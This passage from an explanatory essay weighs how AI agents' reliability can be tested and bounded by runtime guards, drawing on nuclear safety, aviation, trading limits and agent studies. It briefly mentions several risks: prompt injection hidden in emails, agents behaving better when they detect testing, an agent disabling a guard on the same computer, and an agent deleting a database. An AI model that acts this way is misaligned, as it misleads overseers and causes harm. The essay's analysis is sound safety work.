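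The test jobs must have the same mix of inputs as the jobs in later use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix be "identical", and give the example of a program with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the program then stops doing its normal work. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, a program with no recorded failures will start to fail repeatedly, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

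Agents have a close equivalent in *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Testing an agent on three thousand ordinary emails would provide almost no evidence about this risk, because an attacker doesn't pick emails at random.

Without a known operating domain, a tester can't draw a fair sample of the tasks a system will face. A reactor trip system responds to a list of disturbances that engineers have studied for decades, whereas a general-purpose agent's tasks depend on what its users will request. A developer could sample last month's requests, but people change what they ask for, especially once they hear that the agent no longer needs watching.

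Software can also depend on its surroundings in ways its makers don't know about. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't use satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Independence between demands is easier to arrange. Many protection systems return to the same starting state after each demand, so one demand can't affect the next. An agent that keeps notes between jobs doesn't start each one in the same state, and in the AISI test some agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. A developer can wipe the agent's memory after each job, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

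Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. If the people or programs checking the results miss half of the harmful mistakes, 3,000 apparently clean jobs support no limit lower than 2 harmful mistakes per 1,000 jobs. People soon notice a deleted database, but the organiser may never learn that her agent sent the guests' medical details to the wrong hotel.

### What a model update does to the record

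ONR expects a company that changes its safety software to analyse how the change affects each safety function and to test the new version on identical equipment. With conventional software, engineers can often show that changing one part doesn't affect another, and keep the existing evidence for the unaffected part. Retraining a language model adjusts numbers that affect all of its behaviour, so no part is unaffected and engineers can't carry evidence over in this way.

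A new model may well be better than the last on average and still fail in a new way on one job in a thousand, even if it does better on 990 of them. The reliability claim concerns failures that rare, so a developer can't support it just by showing that new models are usually better. The cautious course is to gather the evidence again after every update. This is practical with automatic tests, but if the evidence comes from a year of actual use, the developer may have replaced the model before the year is over.

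### Errors over many steps

A job usually takes an agent many steps, and the risk of failure adds up across them. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 95 percent of the time (0.999⁵⁰). For the job to succeed 99.9 percent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 50,000 attempts.

The steps in a real job are not independent. An agent often notices an error and repairs it, as the agents that translated Bun did with thousands of lines that wouldn't compile. The simple calculation therefore overstates the risk of failure. But one wrong assumption early in a job can spoil everything that follows, as when the PocketOS agent assumed it was deleting a test copy.

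Researchers sometimes summarise an agent's ability on long jobs as a *task horizon*, the length of job, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the agent completes at a given success rate. Suppose an agent completes half of all ten-hour jobs, and its risk of failure is the same in every minute of work. It would then complete 80 percent of jobs that last a little over three hours, but would reach 99.9 percent only on jobs of about 52 seconds. Real agents' risk of failure will not be constant, but an agent with a long horizon at 50 percent can still have a very short one at the success rates that safety engineers ask for.

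A task horizon is also based on whether an agent completes its jobs, not on whether it causes harm. An agent that finds no hotel and says so has failed, but the organiser has lost only a little time. An agent that books an excellent hotel after sending the guest list to a stranger counts as successful, despite the harm. A task horizon therefore can't show whether an agent is safe to leave alone.

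### How consistent agents are now

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability separately from ability. They used two sets of tasks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 open-ended tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its original 50 tasks because the others contained errors.

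Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Its consistency score for a task was (2s − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because a user can predict them. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

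All the models were fairly inconsistent, often failing when they repeated a task they were able to do. Over 24 months of new releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they mention other possible explanations. The agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

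Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately than older ones. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse. An agent with this weakness that is designed to stop and ask when unsure will ask for help at the wrong moments, even if it correctly estimates that it is right 80 percent of the time.

The findings on harm are more encouraging. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues keep these results out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster. They used a language model to detect the violations and acknowledge that it can make mistakes.

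Benchmarks of this size can compare models, but they can't establish that any model meets a demanding standard. Twenty-six tasks with five attempts each make 130 runs. Even a perfect record would show only that the rate of harmful mistakes is below about 2.3 percent, and the true upper limit is higher because the runs repeat the same 26 situations. Demonstrating SIL 2 would require at least 300 runs without a harmful mistake, each in a different situation.

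Rabanser and colleagues think agents should have to be more reliable the more autonomy they are given. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but they would not accept it running alone.

### The limits of testing

For the most dangerous systems, testing alone can't supply the proof. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center in 1993, makes this argument. The target in US aviation is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure. One computer running day and night would need more than 340,000 years, and 10,000 computers would need 34 years.

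Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, which they say would still require far too much testing. The other is to run several separately written versions of a program and assume that they fail independently, an assumption that proved false for hardware in the case of Salem's breakers. Littlewood came to a similar view in a 1993 paper with Lorenzo Strigini. He also writes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

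A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Suppose a tester starts with no idea of an agent's error rate and treats every value as equally likely. After *n* jobs without a mistake, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or roughly one half. So if an agent does 3,000 jobs a day across all its users, and the only evidence is one day without a mistake, there is about an even chance of at least one mistake the next day.

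Combining several weak checks does not by itself let a developer claim reliability beyond the limit. If three filters each miss one harmful action in ten, the calculation that they would together miss one in 1,000 assumes that they fail independently. ONR warns its inspectors about such calculations. Unless a company builds and proves the checks as safety systems, it should claim a combined chance of failure no lower than about 1 in 10, because it is hard to know which software faults they share.

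These arguments are weaker against ordinary agents than their titles suggest. A conference agent doesn't need a failure rate as low as once in a billion hours. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, takes a manageable number of tests. The main difficulty for an agent is meeting the conditions that make those tests valid evidence.

### Simulation, narrower tasks, field experience and proof

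Simulation is the obvious way to get a large number of test cases. If a simulated booking costs $2, an invented price, then 3,000 of them cost $6,000 and 46,000 cost $92,000, less than the Bun translation cost. Hook and colleagues ran more than 60,000 simulated recoveries for light aircraft. They could describe the terrain and the physics, but simulated hotel managers would have to be confused, busy or dishonest as often as real ones are. ONR wants companies to justify any simulated inputs and to use real ones as far as practicable.

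An AI agent may be able to tell when it is being tested, which a reactor's trip breaker cannot do. The Singapore report lists evaluations that still work under this condition as a research priority. If an agent behaves better in tests than at work, more tests will only make people more confident in an overestimate of its reliability.

Narrowing the task helps more. An agent that only moves dental appointments has an operating domain that someone can describe and sample. Its worst mistake is also fairly mild, so it needs less proof. Rabanser and colleagues found better progress on structured tasks, which also suggests that narrowing helps. However, the narrowed agent is no longer general-purpose. A developer could partly avoid this by certifying one kind of job at a time and requiring approval for the rest, as long as something other than the agent's own judgement decides which kind of job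 it is doing.

Field experience has the great advantage of real inputs. An agent with many users can do 3,000 jobs in an afternoon, and 1,000 copies running without a break would collect 300,000 hours in two weeks. That would be enough for SIL 1 in continuous operation if the hours were free of failures and independent. They might not be independent, because copies running in the same two weeks meet the same websites and news. Rare actions take much longer to accumulate. A company that lets its agent delete one database a month would need 250 years to record 3,000 deletions, so it would have to rely on records from many other companies, whose systems may differ from its own.

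A record earned under supervision can overstate an agent's reliability. Suppose an agent proposes 3,000 payments, a manager rejects four of them as wrong, and no money is lost. The agent failed four times, even though its combined record with the manager is perfect. Developers who want to follow the Singapore principle should therefore count the actions that people stopped as well as those that went wrong. Supervised work is a relatively safe way to collect the evidence for ending supervision, because few of the mistakes would do any damage before people stopped them.

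Engineers can sometimes avoid sampling by using formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. ONR mentions such proofs as one way to check that a safety system's machine code matches its specification. Nobody can write a specification for arranging a good conference, let alone prove that a language model meets it, but an engineer can write one for a guard that blocks any payment above $500. The proof then has to cover only the guard.

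## Complex systems run inside simple automatic limits: aircraft, trading and software agents

Proving that a guard is correct helps only if the guard can prevent serious harm whatever the agent does. Some engineers think guards often can. They would treat devices such as the reactor trip as a precedent, and let the agent act unsupervised only within the limits the guard can enforce.

### Using a program that nobody can verify

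In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proven to work, and the other is much faster but too complicated to verify. The fast program runs first, inside a verified layer that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The layer then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program gets it wrong or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

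The result is always correct, even if a new program or a person replaces the fast program. This is because a sorted list is easy to check, and nobody uses the list until it has passed the check.

A computer usually can't tell whether a steering command is the best one, but it may be able to tell whether the aircraft could still recover afterwards. Sha's *Simplex* design relies on the second check. A complex controller runs the system until a simple, verified monitor predicts that the controller's next command could make recovery impossible. A verified backup controller then takes over. The monitor allows every other command, so Simplex prevents disasters without ensuring that the complex controller does its job well.

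Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software, while its secondary controller uses simpler rules that were developed for the 747 and had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

### What the monitor has to know

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains why a monitor can't wait until the system reaches a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it is too late to stop. The monitor therefore has to identify which states the backup can still recover from.

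For a car heading toward a wall, the calculation is short. If *v* is its speed, *a* its strongest braking and *d* the distance to the wall, the car can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2 × a × d.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car travels another 2 metres between checks, so the backup has to brake when about 27 metres remain. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same kind of margin, based on how fast the system can change and how long each step lasts.

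Simplex therefore needs a boundary that the monitor can measure, enough time to recover before the system crosses it, and a backup that works. The monitor and the backup also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes either of them. This is a reason to run a software agent's guard where the agent can't reach it, because an agent that can run any program on the same computer might be able to switch the guard off.

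Defining the boundary is often the difficult part. In a complicated system, engineers may be able to prove recovery from only a small share of the states that are actually recoverable, so the backup takes over more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the description of the recoverable region as a constraint on any safe switching rule.

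In return, engineers don't have to verify the guard again when they change the complex controller. This would solve much of the problem that model updates create for an agent's test record. Hobbs and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Air Force laboratory behind Auto GCAS, see the design as a near-term way to certify autonomous controllers. ASTM has published a standard for using it in unmanned aircraft.

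Hobbs and colleagues also say that a guard should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. The guard's guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and fails if the real aircraft behaves too differently from the model. Limits can also conflict. In one design, a drone that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area avoids the ground first, and may leave the area as a result.

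### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, first let machine-learning controllers fly it in combat manoeuvres in December 2022, under the Air Combat Evolution programme. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That September, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024 but did not say who won.

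The learned controllers flew within limits on what the aircraft could do, and safety pilots aboard could switch them off. DARPA said the pilots never had to switch them off during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to show that such controllers seldom need stopping.

The X-62A meets the conditions for Simplex fairly well. Computers can measure quantities such as altitude and g-force, and F-16s already had a reliable way to fly without the learned controller. But the backup also included a trained pilot who watched throughout the flight. The tests are therefore a good precedent for trying an unverified controller under supervision, but a weaker one for running it unsupervised.

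The flight limits also apply only to how the aircraft flies. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A for about an hour while AI flew it. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight was little evidence for that trust, because a limit on g-force can't prevent an attack on the wrong target. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, addresses combat beyond visual range, where a controller must rely more on sensors to identify what it is facing.

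### Limits on automated trading

Trading algorithms are a closer precedent for agents than airbags are, because firms choose the speed at which the algorithms act alone. They place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. In the United States, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to be duplicates, or have an unreasonable price or size. Brokers must control the checks themselves, so customers can't turn them off.

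Knight Capital, a large American broker, lacked effective limits when its trading system malfunctioned in August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, new orders accidentally activated the old code, which kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders.

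In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running the old code too, which made the losses worse.

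Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If an automatic limit had blocked further orders once these positions reached $100 million, trading would have stopped after about 40 seconds, assuming the positions grew at a steady rate. At the same percentage loss, the mistake would have cost about $7 million. The limit would have worked without anyone first tracing the fault to the old code.

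The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under it, paying $12 million. Knight was legally required to install a safeguard but didn't have one that worked. Salem had a similar problem with its poorly maintained breakers.

A working limit still allows bad trades that the firm can afford. It also can't stop many firms from selling at once, each within its own limit. To guard against that, US exchanges pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

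Trading suits guards well because an algorithm has few possible actions and the broker can measure its exposure in dollars. A general-purpose agent with a payment card can have a similar spending limit. This would partly limit *C*, the harm from a mistaken action in the rough test for acting at once, which seemed unlimited for such an agent. If a guard caps total payments at $500, *C* is at most $500 for payments but still unlimited for emails.

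### Turning a company's rules into checks

A company that uses an agent for customer service usually writes its rules into the agent's instructions and relies on the model to follow them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of these rules ordinary code could enforce. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and block the cancellation if the flight has already left.

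They studied the rules for three simulated agents, which handled airline bookings, a car's voice controls and medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74 percent. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing two values or making the user confirm an action. The enforceable share ranged from 17 of 18 rules for the car to 34 of 57 for medical records. A language model wrote the medical rules, so a hospital's real rules might give a different figure.

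Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the guards. Both versions had the full rules in their instructions:

| Agent | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guards | Tasks completed without guards | Tasks completed with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car voice assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
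| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guards, no run broke a rule that the guards enforced, because they are designed to reject any action that would break one. The study didn't measure how often the agents broke the other rules. Without guards, the medical agent broke a rule in 62 percent of runs in which simulated users tried to trick it into doing so.

More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks with the guards as without them. The airline gain, from 68 to 70 percent, is one task out of 50 and could be due to chance, but the gains for the car and medical agents are less likely to be. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent told why an action was blocked can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

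The models are older than today's best, and GPT-5 broke far fewer airline rules than GPT-4o did. A better model might break even fewer, but a company that wants to rule out an action altogether would still need the check.

Writing a check also requires knowledge of the field it covers. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical rules they considered enforceable because they lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as the correct dosage units for different drugs.

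### Acting before a rule is broken

A check on a single action can miss danger that builds up slowly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Collecting a parcel from the front door breaks no rule, but a second errand may keep the robot away too long.

ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It estimates how often one situation leads to another from records of earlier runs, and uses these estimates to calculate the chance that the robot will stay safe. If that chance falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard intervenes.

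In tests with household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 percent, while the agent still completed about 80 percent as many tasks as before. A stricter version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by about 94 percent, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. Both versions reduced task completion more than the simple checks on airline bookings did, probably because a guard that acts on predictions sometimes interrupts a task that would have ended safely.

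Halting may also be the wrong response. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Refusal to Recovery* that an agent steering a car toward an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. Similarly, if an agent arranging a conference cancels one hotel and a guard then blocks the booking at another, the guests have nowhere to stay. The developer could avoid this by requiring the agent to book the new hotel before cancelling the old one, so that stopping between steps does little harm.

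Pandya and colleagues train a guard to replace an agent's dangerous actions with safer ones. They define failure by its result, such as a shopping agent leaving its user with less than a month's living costs. The guard learns from simulated outcomes which actions are likely to cause such failures, and one guard can work with different language models. In simulated driving and shopping, it prevented more harm than guards that only block actions, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

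Pandya and colleagues think this approach could extend to the full range of modern agents. Sha's guard is simple enough to verify, but theirs is a trained model, so users would need evidence that it predicts correctly in real conditions. Getting that evidence would involve much of the testing problem that a simple guard was meant to avoid.

### Harms with no measurable boundary

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule that code couldn't enforce: those about tone, those against making things up, those about following a procedure in order, and those that need common sense. For example, an airline might tell its agent not to offer compensation unless a customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably recognise every way of asking. The airline could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who asks for "some money back" would get nothing.

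Privacy can be just as hard to define. A guard can stop the conference agent from emailing anyone outside a list of approved hotels, but it can't easily determine whether a particular hotel needs to know that a guest has epilepsy. That depends on the guest's wishes and on what the hotel will do with the information.

A guard could instead monitor whether the agent is in a familiar situation and stop it if it isn't. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that such a monitor relies on engineers defining the operating domain completely, which can be a problem even for a system that only interprets what its sensors detect. An agent can meet an even wider range of situations through email.

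Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single guard can cover everything, because some of the necessary information arrives late. A guard can check that a care robot's plan matches the carer's instructions before the robot sets off. But sensors can reveal only later that a room is closed for a medical procedure, and a guard can limit the force of the robot's arm only during a handover. They propose a separate guard for each stage.

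If each of the three guards works 99 percent of the time, the chance that all three work is at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97, or 97 percent, even if their failures are related. Nobody yet has a sound way to estimate each guard's reliability from an agent's records, and Bensalem and colleagues say that developers would have to estimate it again after replacing the model. The old estimate still holds only if the guard's protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves, as with a fixed spending limit.

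### How much autonomy a guard can support

Some people draw the optimistic conclusion from this work that a good guard makes broad autonomy acceptable, because nobody has to trust the system inside it. Sha's sorting example fully supports this, and aircraft and trading largely support it. Pandya and colleagues hope to make this approach work for agents in general.

Hong and colleagues conclude more narrowly that guards support autonomy for agents with a fixed job and few tools, while general-purpose agents "remain too risky". They reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules that applied across tasks, compared with five of the 25 for specialised agents. Such rules may still be possible, since the review covered only what researchers have written down. But the finding is consistent with how hard it is to list what an agent must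 never do when its users may ask for anything.

The conference agent shows how much a developer could guarantee with the simple checks available now:

| Possible harm | Check before the action | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending too much | Total payments stay within $500 | The agent wastes the $500 |
| Sending guests' details to a stranger | The recipient is on an approved list | The agent sends them to the wrong hotel on the list |
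| Deleting the organiser's files | The agent has no permission to delete or change them | A fault in the permission system |
| Promising a guest something false | None that code can enforce reliably | The guest relies on the promise |

The organiser could reasonably let this agent pay deposits on its own, since she knows the most she can lose. The same guards give her no similar assurance about what it writes to her guests. She could read those emails before they go out, or have the agent send only messages she has written in advance. If she lets it write and send emails without either safeguard, she is relying on the model, however good the other guards are.

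The second conclusion is therefore better supported for general-purpose agents today, although it still allows considerable autonomy. Even an agent that can run any program may work unsupervised for days on an isolated copy of a company's software, provided the isolation holds and someone tests the result before using it. Isolation doesn't depend on analyzing the programs, because it only has to keep them away from everything else.
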